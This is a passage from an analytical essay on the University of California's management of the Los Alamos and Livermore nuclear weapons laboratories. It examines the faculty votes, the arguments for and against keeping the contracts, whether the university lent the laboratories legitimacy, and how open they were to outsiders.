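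In the committee's view, good research or efficient management could not make up for a failure to contribute to human well-being, because an activity that fails that test isn't an appropriate public service. But the committee declined to say whether nuclear weapons passed. Some people believed that the weapons deterred war and others that they made it more likely, and the committee told its colleagues to decide for themselves. Whether the weapons contribute to well-being is partly a factual question, which nobody could settle, and partly a question of how much risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Because the committee left this criterion open, its verdict rested on the other four, which allowed trade-offs.

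The committee also confused two questions under this heading. It asked whether the *university's operation* of the laboratories contributed to well-being, but discussed whether *developing nuclear weapons* did. If the government would have gone on designing the same weapons under another operator, the university's choice affected human well-being only through differences between the two operators. In that case, a professor's view of whether the weapons were harmful or necessary would not settle whether the university should run the laboratories. This reasoning wouldn't persuade someone who thought it wrong to help make such weapons whatever the consequences, but the criterion was about consequences.

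The Academic Council forwarded the report without reviewing it in detail, and several of its members said that some of the criteria didn't match the university's existing practice. Kohn, a leading critic in the test-ban dispute, had sat on the committee, so at least one member already had views on the question. The majority didn't object to all military work. *Weapons Labs*, a Los Angeles Times opinion article supporting the majority's conclusions, objected to weapons work in peacetime, and the 1996 committee likewise accepted that a national emergency such as the Second World War could justify secret research at a university.

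### How 64 per cent became 28 per cent

In the spring of 1990, 64.4 per cent of the 4,791 faculty who voted supported the committee's proposal to phase out the contracts, with majorities on all nine campuses. According to the Los Angeles Times' *UC President Asks Renewal of Pacts for Weapon Labs*, support was strongest at Santa Barbara (312 to 75) and weakest at Irvine (204 to 201). The 1996 committee put turnout at 45 per cent, one of the highest the Senate had recorded. President Gardner's aides put it at 42 per cent and argued that the vote might overstate the opposition.

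The chair of the Academic Council reported the result to the Regents as 28 per cent for, 15 per cent against and 57 per cent "other", according to the University of California Academic Senate. "Other" almost certainly means professors who did not vote, because the first two figures add up to 43 per cent, which is close to the turnout, and their ratio is nearly the same as that of the votes cast. Each figure would be accurate as a share of everyone eligible, but together they made a majority of nearly two to one look like a minority. A Regent might also have taken "other" to mean that most professors held some third view. Reporting the turnout separately would have been clearer.

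This presentation probably didn't decide the outcome, since the Regents knew that many professors objected. One of them, Yvonne Brathwaite Burke, said at the September meeting that the faculty's opposition concerned her, but she supported renewal. Gardner and his scientific advisers had already recommended it. Karl Hufbauer, a historian who had served on the 1989 committee, predicted that the vote wouldn't be close.

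Critics had little chance to be heard before the committee vote. The meeting fell on Rosh Hashanah, and university officials refused requests to postpone the vote for people who would miss it. Charles Schwartz, a Berkeley physicist and the laboratories' most persistent opponent, spent most of a day trying to see Gardner, and police arrested him for trespassing when he refused to leave at closing time. A committee of the Regents then backed renewal unanimously, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Renew Nuclear Labs Role, UC Urged*, and negotiations went ahead. In November 1992 the full board approved the new contracts 16 to 1. The one opponent, Lieutenant Governor Leo McCarthy, wanted a commitment to more civilian research.

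### The case for staying

Gardner defended the university by arguing that for 45 years Congress and presidents of both parties had wanted it to run the laboratories, and that it was serving the country by agreeing. James Kane, who handled the university's relations with the laboratories, said in 1985 that nuclear weapons would exist as long as Congress voted for them, and that citizens were better off with the university managing the work. On this view, elected officials had settled whether to build the weapons, and the university had only to decide whether it could help do the job well.

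The Energy Research Advisory Board backed the university in 1979 because, it said, the factors that had made university management beneficial were "lasting and fundamental". The board also acknowledged that the laboratories were a considerable burden on the university and caused "turmoil and even anguish" there. But its task was to advise DOE, so its recommendation is better evidence of what the government gained than of whether the university should accept the burden.

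Sidney Drell of the President's Council made a fuller case when he reported its grades to the Regents in January 1996. According to the UC Academic Senate's *The Eyes of Texas Are on Los Alamos* (1996), he said the university's oversight ensured the laboratories' independence and high standards. He also warned against giving Los Alamos and Livermore different managers, since their national security programmes were closely integrated. Drell knew the laboratories well, but he was judging a system he helped to run. His second argument fits poorly with the original case for Livermore as a competitor to Los Alamos.

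Many defenders also argued that a worse operator would replace the university. Jeremiah Hallisey, a Regent, asked in 1985 whether the public would prefer that Union Carbide, a chemical company, run the laboratories. Other supporters said that a corporation would be more likely to promote its own weapons and less likely to tolerate dissent.

The evidence for this was mixed. The outside experts whom the 1989 committee interviewed all said nobody could run the laboratories better than the university, and that some alternatives would damage them. But several thought other arrangements would work just as well. There were also alternatives to a large corporation. The Energy Research Advisory Board had said that if the university left, DOE should first consider an independent nonprofit corporation. In December 1995 the University of Texas, leading a group of institutions, told the Energy Secretary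 it was interested in running Los Alamos.

The argument also depended on the operator making a real difference, which was hard to reconcile with what the presidents insisted, that they left the programme to the directors and DOE. The critics had a similar difficulty, because if the university had almost no influence, its departure would hardly have slowed the arms race. Schwartz answered that the university's reputation helped the laboratories win approval for their weapons, so leaving would matter even if the university managed nothing.

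After 1992 a larger fee made it harder to defend the university's role as a public service. The new contracts described the university as managing Livermore "for no loss or gain". Yet the Los Angeles Times' *UC Renews Pacts With Energy, Weapons Labs* (1992) quotes Gardner's successor, Jack Peltason, as saying that what had been a civic responsibility was now "a great opportunity for major benefit to the university", by which he meant the fee and the chances for intellectual exchange. Part of the fee increase was to cover the greater financial risk the university took on under these contracts, and it planned a $15 million reserve against accidents.

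### Was 1990 the exception?

In 1996 the research policy committee applied the same five criteria, again found that the university's role failed them, and asked for another vote on phasing out the contracts. This time the Senate's leaders resisted. Four professors on the university's laboratory council, including the Academic Council's chair and vice chair, wrote that the report conflated ethical and objective issues. They feared that the Regents would dismiss a demand to leave and that the faculty would then lose any chance to improve the contracts. Warren Gold, who chaired the committee, replied in the UC Academic Senate's *DOE Labs Issue Comes Front and Center* (1996) that the 1990 vote had produced better contracts.

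In April the Academic Council publicly supported reforming the university's management of the laboratories instead of ending it. It wanted a Senate representative on the negotiating team, a fixed share of the laboratories' budgets for unclassified work, and an end to the constant movement of staff between the laboratories and the office that oversaw them. Some campuses held the ballots anyway.

| Year | Who voted | Question | For keeping the laboratories | For leaving | Participation |
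|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970 | All campuses | Sever the relationship? | 57% | 43% | 3,990 votes |
| 1985 | Berkeley | Keep the ties? | 52% | 48% | 737 votes |
| 1990 | All campuses | Phase out the contracts? | 35.6% | 64.4% | 4,791 votes, 42 to 45% |
| 1996 | Santa Barbara | Endorse phasing out? | 48% | 52% | 35% |
| 1996 | Berkeley | Phase out the contracts? | Majority | Minority | |
| 2004 | All campuses | Bid to keep the laboratories? | 67% | 21% | 3,271 replies |

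The Santa Barbara figures come from the UC Academic Senate's *UC Should Retain Management Of DOE Labs, Council Says* (1996). The 2004 figures come from the Senate's *UC Faculty Senate Endorses Competition for National Labs* (2004), which also reports an overall 1996 result of 61 per cent for renewal and 39 per cent against. That result needs some caution because it is presented as a vote on the contracts for all three laboratories, whereas the 1996 proposition concerned only the two weapons laboratories, and only four campuses had held ballots on it by June.

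Among these votes, the 1990 one looks more like an exception than the start of a trend. It came after the quarrel over the test ban and accusations that Livermore officials had exaggerated their progress on missile defence. The Cold War was ending, but the laboratories still spent their budgets mainly on military work. The 1990 vote was also the only systemwide vote held after a committee had recommended leaving. The faculty took their committee's advice, as they had in 1970, when the committee recommended staying and seeking changes.

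Some professors seem to have changed their minds soon afterwards. Santa Barbara voted on nearly the same proposition twice, and the share in favour of leaving fell from 81 per cent in 1990 to 52 per cent in 1996. By then the government planned to maintain its weapons without nuclear tests, which removed much of the reason for the 1987 complaint. The 1992 contracts had also brought more campus research money and more thorough scientific review. None of the ballots included a question about voters' reasons, so it's difficult to say how much each change mattered.

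The 2004 poll asked professors for their reasons. Supporters of a bid mainly cited the quality and national benefit of the laboratories' unclassified research, which made up nearly half of their research, and the collaborations with faculty and students. Opponents mainly said that the missions of a weapons laboratory and a university were incompatible. The question had also changed. Congress had required DOE to hold a competition, so professors were deciding whether the university should compete to keep managing the laboratories, and a vote to bid was not quite a vote for the old arrangement.

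Opposition fell much more than support rose between the two votes. About 1,700 professors voted against phasing out the contracts in 1990, and about 2,200 supported a bid in 2004, a gain of about 500. Over the same period, the number voting the other way fell by about 2,400, from roughly 3,100 to 700. Some opponents may have changed sides, but many probably had retired or did not answer a two-week electronic poll about a decision they expected to lose.

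### Students, and the return of weapons manufacture

Students objected more consistently than the faculty. The university's student association condemned the 1987 renewal, and students demonstrated outside the Regents' meeting in 1990. When two committees of the Regents met in May 2005 to consider bidding for Los Alamos, about 40 students and other opponents of nuclear weapons interrupted them. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Moves Toward Bid to Keep Role at Los Alamos* reported that police lined the front of the room and the Regents left by a side door while the protesters shouted. Both committees voted unanimously to bid. The full board agreed the next day by 11 to 1, with no discussion, according to the Times' *UC Regents OK Lab Bid*.

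In 2006 members of a student group, the Coalition to Demilitarize UC, read the UC Regents a resolution that Berkeley's student government had passed unanimously. It called on the university to leave the company that ran Los Alamos and to stay out of future competitions. In 2007 students went on hunger strike over the university's role. The students relied much less than the faculty did on arguments about contracts and oversight. They appealed to international law, the environment and humanity, so a better advisory committee was unlikely to satisfy them.

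Faculty and students came closest to agreeing about the manufacture of weapon components. Los Alamos had long designed weapons, but by 2004 it was also taking on production of their parts. Only 25 per cent of the professors who answered that year's poll thought this was appropriate for the university to manage, although two thirds wanted the university to bid for the laboratories. Many of them could accept designing weapons and studying how they age as research, but not making parts.

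The Senate's assembly acted on this in February 2008 by endorsing a resolution on limiting the university's role in manufacturing nuclear weapons. *University of California Academic Senate and other resolutions & articles*, a collection by the Los Alamos Study Group, a New Mexico group that follows the laboratory, shows that the dispute concerned "pits", the plutonium cores of warheads. The following month the Senate's chair, Michael Brown, took a complaint to the Regents. Snodgrass (2008), in *UC regents open discussion on laboratories*, reports that Lieutenant Governor John Garamendi, himself a Regent, was "deeply disturbed" by what he heard there. But the Senate could only advise, and by then the university was one of several partners in a company whose programme the government set.

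### What the objectors won

Four decades of objections brought a series of new bodies and funds:

| Period | Change | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| After 1970 | More open searches for directors; scientific advisers to the president | The advisers dealt almost entirely with technical quality |
| About 1980 | Regents' oversight committee; assistant for laboratory affairs | Replaced the stronger board of overseers |
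| Late 1980s | $5 million for non-nuclear research and a peace-studies programme | Small beside the laboratories' budgets |
| 1988 | Three liaison officers | Only one in post by October 1989 |
| 1992 | New laboratory council; more campus research money | Many of the oversight staff came from the laboratories |
| 2007 | Senate committee on laboratory issues | Advisory only |

Some of these were plainly attempts to win over the faculty. The Scientist's *National Lab Briefs* describes the $5 million as DOE's effort to appease professors unhappy with the laboratories, and the peace-studies institute was part of a bargain for their support. Critics could reasonably call that buying consent, but the institute outlasted the bargain and did independent work on arms control.

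Gold's claim that the 1990 vote improved the contracts is harder to judge. The improvements followed the vote, and the new oversight panel addressed a complaint the faculty had made for twenty years. But the federal audits had also given DOE reasons to demand tighter contracts. The vote probably helped more with the research money and scientific review than with the business terms.

Faculty opposition also helped the university keep its contracts, according to Charles Curtis, the Deputy Secretary of Energy, though few of the opponents can have wanted this. In May 1996 DOE decided to extend the contracts instead of inviting other bidders. The UC Academic Senate's *DOE Decides to Extend Lab Contracts* (1996) quotes Curtis as saying that the opposition had "played a role", because a competition would have forced the Regents into a divisive decision about whether to take part, although the university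 had said it would not. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary gave other reasons, including the need for stability while the laboratories learned to maintain weapons without testing them.

The Regents approved the resulting five-year extensions in September 1997 (Malaspina, 1997, *Regents approve national laboratory contracts*). Opposition on the board had already fallen from five votes in 1980 to three in 1987 and one in 1992. One Regent voted against the Los Alamos bid in 2005. In November 2017, the board voted to bid for that contract again, unanimously according to the left-wing magazine Socialist Viewpoint.

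## Did the university lend the laboratories legitimacy?

Charles Schwartz argued that the university's reputation helped the laboratories win approval for their weapons. This is a claim that the university lent them legitimacy, meaning that some audience accepted their work as proper because a university ran them, whether or not the work deserved it. The effect could differ between audiences. University management might reassure an official in Washington, mean little to a physicist at another university and anger a student at Berkeley. The best evidence that it helped concerns a few federal officials and the laboratories' own staff. There is almost no evidence that it helped with the general public.

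### Cover or independence?

Critics said the university gave the laboratories cover without governing their work. Governor Jerry Brown, who called the university's management a sham, also described the university as "basically a cover and an insulating mechanism" that let the laboratories do much as they pleased, according to the Los Angeles Times. Schwartz said in 1985 that the laboratories wore a "cloak of academic impartiality" while they pushed a product. John Holdren, a Berkeley professor of energy and resources, said the university did not manage the laboratories and "just gives the erroneous impression that there is some oversight and control".

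For Holdren to be right, the university had to exercise little control, outsiders had to believe it exercised more, and that belief had to make them more willing to accept the weapons. The university's limited control is well documented. Some evidence suggests that outsiders overestimated it. The University of California Academic Senate's research policy committee wrote in 1996 that most people unfamiliar with the contracts believed the faculty had an active role. But the committee cited no survey, and nobody seems to have shown that this belief made anyone more willing to accept nuclear weapons.

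Supporters replied that university management made the laboratories' advice more trustworthy. Paul Brown, a weapons scientist at Livermore, made this case to a conference of the New York Academy of Sciences in *Ethics and Nuclear Weapons Research* (1989). He argued that university employees were freer from political and bureaucratic pressure than people in government or industry, so they could say when a weapon was a bad idea.

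His main example was the MX, a large nuclear missile that the Reagan administration was struggling to base safely. In 1982 Charles Townes, a Nobel Prize-winning physicist at Berkeley, led a presidential commission on the problem. Livermore was developing the missile's warhead, but its analysts had concluded that every proposed basing scheme was flawed. Townes wrote to the university's president in February 1983 that most industrial organisations had been cautious about contradicting Pentagon policy, while the people from Livermore had been willing to disagree. He thought this was partly because the management structure protected them from "obvious pressures" on commercial and government laboratories.

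Townes's letter is better evidence than most of what either side offered, because he had watched companies and a university-run laboratory advise on the same question. But it is still one professor's impression of one study, written to the head of his own university.

Townes thought the laboratories' distance from the government let their scientists be honest, and Governor Brown thought it let them promote weapons. Both could have been right. A university could protect scientists from the Pentagon just by employing them, but it couldn't correct the laboratories' own enthusiasm for building and testing weapons unless somebody at the university examined their advice.

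William Frazer, the university's senior vice president for academic affairs, told the University of California Academic Senate's special committee of 1989 that the connection with the university widened the range of opinion, but that the laboratories were "inherently not going to give a balanced view". The committee was "far from sure" that the connection made a significant difference. The university's name was some evidence that the scientists could stand up to Washington, but very little evidence that anyone had checked their recommendations, because the university's reviewers dealt almost entirely with technical quality.

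### Officials and Congress

The clearest case of someone using the university's name against an official dates from 1983. The Reagan administration was claiming that the Soviet Union was likely breaking a limit on the size of nuclear tests. Roy Woodruff, who ran weapon design at Livermore, told the Washington Post that the evidence neither proved nor disproved a violation. According to Woodruff, as Paul Brown retells it, the Energy Secretary phoned him at 5:30 in the morning to ask how he dared oppose administration policy. Woodruff reminded him that he worked for the University of California, and the Secretary apologised and invited him to Washington to talk.

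Being a university employee helped Woodruff much less when the pressure came from inside his own laboratory. He objected that Edward Teller and a colleague had made overly optimistic claims to senior officials about an X-ray laser for missile defence. Livermore's managers told him they would rather he briefed the officials in person than wrote to them. His letters were not sent, and he resigned his post.

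The debate over nuclear testing is a larger case for judging the laboratories' advice. Hugh Gusterson, an anthropologist who began studying Livermore's scientists in 1987, describes it in the Institute for Advanced Study's *How Do You Know a Nuclear Weapon Works*. In the late 1980s the laboratories argued that they couldn't be sure ageing weapons would work without continued testing. Ray Kidder, a veteran designer at Livermore and the only public dissenter there, told Congress that experienced designers could keep the weapons reliable by remanufacturing them, but the laboratories won the debate.

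In May 1993 Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary invited the laboratories' directors to Washington for two days to make the case for more nuclear tests. They brought a full-size model of a nuclear weapon sliced in half. To their dismay, she had also invited three physicists who favoured a test ban: Kidder, Frank von Hippel of Princeton, and Sidney Drell, who by 1996 chaired the university's own laboratory council. Gusterson interviewed ten people who attended, and all agreed that it went badly for the directors. On the second afternoon one director said that the laboratories could find a way to keep the weapons reliable without tests if they got the same resources as before.

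Gusterson writes that within a decade Livermore went from insisting that testing was essential to saying that it was not. The laboratories may have been sincere both times, because the money bought lasers and supercomputers that gave them other ways to study a weapon. But O'Leary learned that there was an alternative to testing by having people who did not run laboratories challenge the directors. The university employed one of the three physicists who did so, but its management of the laboratories had not produced the challenge. Officials would have been mistaken to take the university's name as a sign that the laboratories' advice had already faced such a challenge.

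In front of Congress, the laboratories seem to have relied more on their science than on their employer. According to Pelfrey, the director of Los Alamos, John Browne, appeared before a congressional committee in 1998 and defended visits by foreign scientists by citing their contributions to research. But scientific prestige did not make officials trust the management. In 1999 a presidential advisory board under Senator Warren Rudman described the laboratories' work as "national jewels" and titled its report "Science at Its Best, Security at Its Worst". Four years later Linton Brooks, the Under Secretary of Energy, told the Regents that management failures at Los Alamos had not harmed its science. He also said he found it hard to see how any organisation could have done more to fix them, but the department still opened the contract to competition.

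By then the academic connection made some officials trust Los Alamos less, whether or not its record justified this. Physics Today's *Is there really a cowboy culture of arrogance at Los Alamos* describes people in power questioning the laboratory's "academic culture" in safety, security and compliance with rules. The article proposed comparing the laboratory's record with those of other weapons laboratories and large industries before accepting the criticism.

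### How weapons scientists justified their work

Gusterson had been an anti-nuclear activist in San Francisco before he went to Livermore to research his book *Nuclear Rites*. According to MIT News' *Anthropologist explores weapons-science culture*, he found that three quarters of the weapons scientists there were active Christians and that they did not fear the weapons they made. Their politics varied, and an unexpected number were liberals who had opposed the Vietnam War. The publisher's summary of the book, University of California Press' *Nuclear Rites*, adds that many were deeply convinced that their work was moral.

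They seem to have based that conviction on deterrence. In *At Peace With The Bomb*, a physicist who spent his career at the weapons laboratories, though not in weapon design, wrote that his colleagues would say they worked on nuclear weapons so that nobody would ever use them. Paul Brown gave the same justification and added that Americans had voted for a strong defence. He brought up the university to explain why scientists could do the work honestly, but wrote about deterrence and arms control when he discussed whether they should do it at all.

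In Gusterson's account of why people chose Livermore, universities appear mainly as an alternative they had rejected. Many didn't want an academic career of low pay, constant grant proposals and a fight for tenure, and they expected industry to restrict their research. Livermore offered good funding and a fair amount of freedom. The university may have helped create those conditions, but that is different from making the weapons seem right.

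Gusterson attributes the scientists' convictions mainly to the laboratory itself. In passages from his book collected by the Los Alamos Study Group, he argues that the laboratory reshaped newcomers' identities as they became weapons scientists, including what they feared and what excited them. Nuclear tests contributed to this, since young designers learned their trade and earned their standing through them. On this account, much of the scientists' moral acceptance of weapons work developed after they had taken the job.

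The same passages include people who thought morality mattered little to employees. Donald King, an administrator who quit and joined the anti-nuclear movement, believed that most employees had needed work and been offered good pay. Debra Rosenthal, who wrote about weapons scientists at Los Alamos and Sandia, reported that the ethics of their work was "never a topic of conversation". Paul Brown, however, maintained that he and his colleagues debated it constantly, and that demonstrators at the gates made them think harder. King had left in protest and Brown was representing his laboratory at an ethics conference, so neither was likely to describe a typical employee.

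Rosenthal criticised scientists at university-run Los Alamos and at Sandia, which the telephone company AT&T managed in the 1980s, for justifying their work with the same patriotic phrases. If she was right, weapons scientists did not need a university employer to feel that their work was acceptable.

The university mattered to how staff saw themselves as professionals. Staff who met the 1989 committee said they were "proud" to work for the university, and praised the "campus-like" atmosphere and high ethical standards in research. They had volunteered to meet the committee and all wanted the university to stay, but they had no obvious reason to invent their pride.

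The university also paid for conversations with some of the laboratories' moral critics. In the mid-1980s, after the American bishops had accepted deterrence only conditionally and temporarily, several Catholic scientists at Livermore persuaded the Bishop of Oakland to hold a series of meetings on nuclear weapons. The university's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation later took over the funding. Almost 100 people from the laboratory, the university and local religious groups attended the seventh meeting, which was held at Livermore. Paul Brown thought the participants had stopped talking past one another, though he did not report that anyone had changed their mind. The organisers kept the press out, so the meetings can have had little effect on public opinion.

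Critics worried more about the effect on people who had not yet chosen a career. David Krieger, president of the Nuclear Age Peace Foundation, told the Regents in July 2008 that their involvement taught students that building nuclear weapons must be acceptable, because a great university did it. In his remarks, as published by Common Dreams, he also predicted that the university would regret having "sold its good name to provide respectability" to nuclear weapons. His argument is plausible, but he offered no evidence from students, and the people who told Gusterson why they had joined mostly cited research, money and freedom.

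### Other scientists and the public

A university's name could encourage professors elsewhere to treat weapons scientists as colleagues. At a faculty forum held before the government opened the contracts to competition, Dennis Matthews, a research centre director at the university's Davis campus, said laboratory employees benefited from the university's academic credibility. UC Davis' *Faculty eye national lab links* also describes professors who gained credibility from the laboratories. Kai Liu, a physicist, said his links with Livermore had helped him win grants and recruit students. The director of the campus cancer centre said Livermore had played a critical role in the centre's recognition by the National Cancer Institute.

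The laboratories had a reputation of their own in unclassified science. The 1989 committee thought their publication record would rival that of most academic institutions. But the university's own physicists still criticised their colleagues' weapons work, as the 1987 letters about the test ban showed.

Matthews asked the forum whether people wanted a company, a government agency or the University of California to guarantee the nuclear stockpile. He evidently expected them to choose the university, and the physicist Joe Kiskis said he would choose it. Socialist Viewpoint reports that some disarmament activists also preferred the university to run the laboratories alone rather than with Bechtel or other large corporations, while others objected that its presence gave the weapons a "mantle of legitimacy".

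Neither side seems to have had a poll that tested whether university management made people trust the laboratories more, and there may never have been one. Such a poll would have to tell one group that a university ran a laboratory, tell another that a company ran the same laboratory, and compare how much each group trusted it. General surveys of confidence in universities do not measure this effect.

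Protests at Livermore are only a rough proxy for the laboratory's legitimacy. In 1982 police arrested more than 1,000 people at a demonstration outside the gates, so some people nearby opposed the laboratory despite the university's name. By 1989, according to Paul Brown, a demonstration rarely drew 100 people. The university ran Livermore throughout, so its name can't explain the decline. Wider changes, such as progress in arms control, probably mattered more.

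### What the university's reputation suffered

The laboratories also affected the university's reputation. President Gardner said in 1987 that the university was surely not running them for "the money or prestige". He later told the 1989 committee that criticism and publicity had been "harmful to the reputation of the University", so much so that he had to spend time on the problem himself.

"Damage control", as the committee called it, had become a serious item on the agenda of the university's leaders. The university had to answer for the laboratories' lobbying against a test ban, the inflated reports about the X-ray laser, and toxic waste. The committee expected such demands to grow. It also thought that the laboratories had harmed relations within the university by causing what it described as deep and lasting disagreements about fundamental values. These divided students from faculty,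 professors from one another and from the administration, and the Regents among themselves. The many professors who voted in 1990 to end the association did not think it had made the laboratories respectable, and some felt that it had made the university less respectable.

The 1996 committee believed that the weapons work had "tarnished the UC public image", but nobody had measured the effect on the university's reputation, and the committee acknowledged that this was difficult to do objectively. It added that the university had hurt itself by failing to protect critics inside the laboratories.

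The university sometimes took the blame for things it had no power to prevent. When the FBI suspected a spy in the weapon design division at Los Alamos, it forbade the laboratory's director to tell the university's president, Richard Atkinson. Atkinson found out a day or so before the New York Times published the story in March 1999, according to Pelfrey. The following year, after two computer drives with classified information went missing and turned up behind a copying machine, the Energy Secretary appointed a panel to address the university's "serious shortcomings" as contractor.

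A Los Alamos employee telephoned an order for equipment to a number that had once belonged to a regular supplier. A car salesman now had the number, and he billed the laboratory $30,000 for a Ford Mustang. No money or car changed hands, but during the purchasing scandal of 2002 newspapers reported that she had tried to buy the car with a laboratory purchase card. The university could not investigate until the FBI had finished, and by then people believed the story. Auditors who went through almost four years of transactions found $3,000 in fraudulent purchases and $320,000 in costs that the government might refuse to pay.

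Mother Jones described a similar pattern after a plutonium leak irradiated five workers at Los Alamos in 1998, writing that the Department of Energy's anger fell "as always" on the university. Kiskis made the same complaint at Davis and wanted any new contract to match the university's public responsibility to its actual control. Governor Brown had said that the university gave the laboratories cover, and on these occasions it also gave the department someone else to blame.

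### How much standing does a university have to lend?

A university can lend a laboratory only the standing it has itself, and American universities have less than they had a decade ago. In June 2026, 38 per cent of adults told Gallup (2026) that they had a great deal or quite a lot of confidence in higher education, compared with 42 per cent in 2025 and 57 per cent in 2015. The poll's margin of error was four points, so the drop since 2025 may be noise, but the 19-point drop since 2015 is too large to be explained that way.

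Confidence also depends heavily on party. In 2026 it was 50 per cent among Democrats, 39 per cent among independents and 23 per cent among Republicans. An encyclopedia article, *Confidence in higher education in the United States*, gives the Democratic figure for 2025 as 61 per cent and reports a Pew survey from that year in which about 70 per cent of Americans thought higher education was heading in the wrong direction. A university operator might therefore reassure one party's voters much more than the other's, which would be a problem for a laboratory that needs money from Congress under either party.

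Americans still have more confidence in universities than in the likely alternatives. In the same June poll, Gallup found that 20 per cent of Americans had confidence in large technology companies, 17 per cent in big business and 9 per cent in Congress. Gallup reported that in 2025 only small business, the military and the police ranked above higher education. If people judge a laboratory by who runs it, a university would probably still give it more legitimacy than a corporation would. But one complaint Gallup lists is that colleges promote political agendas, and people who believe that are unlikely to be impressed by what Schwartz called the cloak of academic impartiality.

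These polls cover higher education as a whole, and people may think better of a university they know. In a 2026 survey of Utah residents reported by Deseret News (2026), 67 per cent had a great deal or a fair amount of confidence in their own state's colleges and universities, while 53 per cent had that much confidence in colleges and universities across the country. The answer options were milder than Gallup's, so the two polls' percentages aren't comparable. If other states are similar, the University of California's name would have inspired more confidence around Livermore than in New Mexico.

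## Did university management make the laboratories more open?

The University of California's defenders believed that its management made the weapons laboratories more open than a company or a government department would have. "More open" could mean that staff were freer to publish, to exchange ideas with outsiders, or to disagree with their managers and the government. Staff did publish a great deal and work with many outsiders, but there is little evidence that they did so because a university ran the laboratories. The university seems to have tolerated staff who dissented more reliably than it protected them.

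### Publishing

According to the University of California Academic Senate's special committee, classified research, whose results staff may share only with people who hold a government security clearance, took up 25 per cent of the budget at Los Alamos and 24 per cent at Livermore in 1989. Yet military programmes took up more than three quarters of both budgets. If these figures are right, at least half of each laboratory's money went to unclassified military work.

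The committee found almost no restrictions on publishing unclassified research. Scientists in the basic research programmes were also fairly free to choose their problems and collaborators, but the Departments of Energy and Defense set the priorities for most other staff. The committee considered academic freedom, meaning full freedom to do research and publish the results, "inoperative" in a large part of the laboratories.

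In 2003, staff produced 1,140 peer-reviewed publications at Livermore and nearly 1,700 at Los Alamos, and each laboratory received more than 70 patents. These figures come from the National Research Council's *Maintaining High Scientific Quality at Los Alamos and Lawrence Livermore National Laboratories* (2004), which advised the government on how to open the laboratories' management contracts to competition without harming the science.

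These counts show that the laboratories had productive scientists, but not that university management made them productive. Showing that would require similar counts from a laboratory with a corporate operator, adjusted for the kind of work it did. The totals also can't show how open the weapons programmes were, because a laboratory could publish many papers on materials and astrophysics while its warhead designers published nothing.

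Los Alamos and Livermore were the main critics of each other's classified weapons work. The National Research Council wrote that they checked each other's work in the absence of normal scrutiny by outside scientists. The government had created that check by paying for two laboratories. Staff strongly believed that sharing an operator helped them cooperate. The Council warned that scientists might exchange less if the operators differed, but it could not say how large the risk was.

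### Working with outsiders

The laboratories were harder for outsiders to visit than the share of classified work suggests. In 1989 work in secure facilities accounted for 75 per cent of the budget at Los Alamos and 55 per cent at Livermore. Visitors to these facilities needed an escort at all times, and in some of them a security clearance as well. Visitors could enter the general site at Los Alamos without a badge, but at Livermore they needed one even for an open building and had to give a social security number to get it.

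Even so, both laboratories worked with many academics. University of California campuses accounted for about 40 per cent of Livermore's research collaborations in 1989 but only about a tenth of Los Alamos's spending on collaborations. Distance probably explains the difference, since Livermore worked mostly with nearby campuses and Los Alamos is in another state. The university's management can't explain it, because the university ran both laboratories.

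The University of California Academic Senate's research policy committee collected more detailed figures for fiscal 1995. The last column shows shares calculated from the committee's counts.

| Type of contact | University of California | Other institutions | University of California share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Livermore: faculty | 223 | 129 | 63% |
| Livermore: other researchers | 97 | 696 | 12% |
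| Los Alamos: faculty on joint publications | 333 | 1,215 | 22% |
| Los Alamos: people with affiliation agreements | 176 | 664 | 21% |
| Los Alamos: research assistants | 49 | 600 | 8% |

The committee reported that the university's overall share at Livermore was 34 per cent, although the counts it printed give 28 per cent. It warned that nobody had defined "interaction" at Livermore, and that some of the joint publications might be internal classified documents.

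A high University of California share doesn't show that a laboratory was open, because a laboratory that worked with no other university would have a share of 100 per cent but be less open. Los Alamos had the smaller share, but it published with more than 1,200 professors from other universities, so it may have been the more open of the two laboratories to the academic world.

Oak Ridge, which a company operated, had closer ties to its neighbouring university in some respects than Los Alamos and Livermore had to the University of California. In several departments at the University of Tennessee, almost half the scientists collaborated with Oak Ridge. That figure isn't directly comparable with Livermore's 40 per cent, which is a share of the laboratory's collaborations. Joint appointments allow a fairer comparison. About a dozen tenured professors held posts at both Oak Ridge and the University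 of Tennessee, and the university ran its entire graduate programme in biomedical science from the laboratory. Few scientists at Los Alamos or Livermore had joint appointments or spent much time on a University of California campus.

The federal government also limited who could visit. After the espionage case at Los Alamos, Senator Rudman's panel listed the foreign visitors' programme among the laboratories' recurring vulnerabilities (President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, 1999). Any operator would have faced the same pressure to restrict visits.

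The university made the laboratories easier for the public to scrutinise. In Science for the People's *Challenging the Weapons Labs*, campaigners said they had persuaded the university to hold public meetings on the contracts. After one meeting, the San Francisco Examiner ran a banner headline about Los Alamos scientists lobbying for the neutron bomb, a story the campaigners had uncovered. In the late 1980s, Berkeley professors used a California law on access to records to obtain documents about Livermore. The public had these opportunities because the university was a public body in California, and a private university might not have provided them.

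### Open work behind the fence

The 1996 committee concluded that professors and laboratory scientists could collaborate closely where a laboratory kept its classified programmes physically separate from its other work. Collaboration became much harder where the two were mixed, even for people who were free to publish their research.

In 1989, Los Alamos spent a quarter of its budget on classified work but three quarters on work in secure facilities, so at least half its budget paid for unclassified work behind security barriers. At Livermore the figure was at least 31 per cent. A professor who wanted to bring students to an unclassified experiment in one of these facilities had to arrange escorts, and perhaps clearances.

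The committee contrasted the weapons laboratories with Lawrence Berkeley and Oak Ridge. The University of California ran Berkeley and a company ran Oak Ridge, yet professors and students worked closely with both. The University of California also ran Los Alamos and Livermore, but security created practical obstacles for nearly all the programmes there, and the committee was not surprised that relatively few collaborations with the campuses had become established.

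This is evidence that separation matters more than the operator, but it comes from only four laboratories, which also differed in other ways. Berkeley and Oak Ridge were close to the universities they worked with, and designing warheads was not their main job. Livermore did less of its work in secure facilities than Los Alamos and collaborated more with the University of California, but it was also much closer to the university's campuses. Either security or distance could explain this pattern, and the committee did not try to distinguish their effects. Still, the committee's explanation is plausible because escorts and clearances take time no matter who employs the scientists.

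The committee also found that the weapons work at Los Alamos and Livermore could not feasibly be separated from the open work, either physically or administratively. The university could pay for more joint projects, as it did after 1992, but it couldn't make either site as open as Berkeley Lab while its main task was nuclear weapons.

### Roy Woodruff and the X-ray laser

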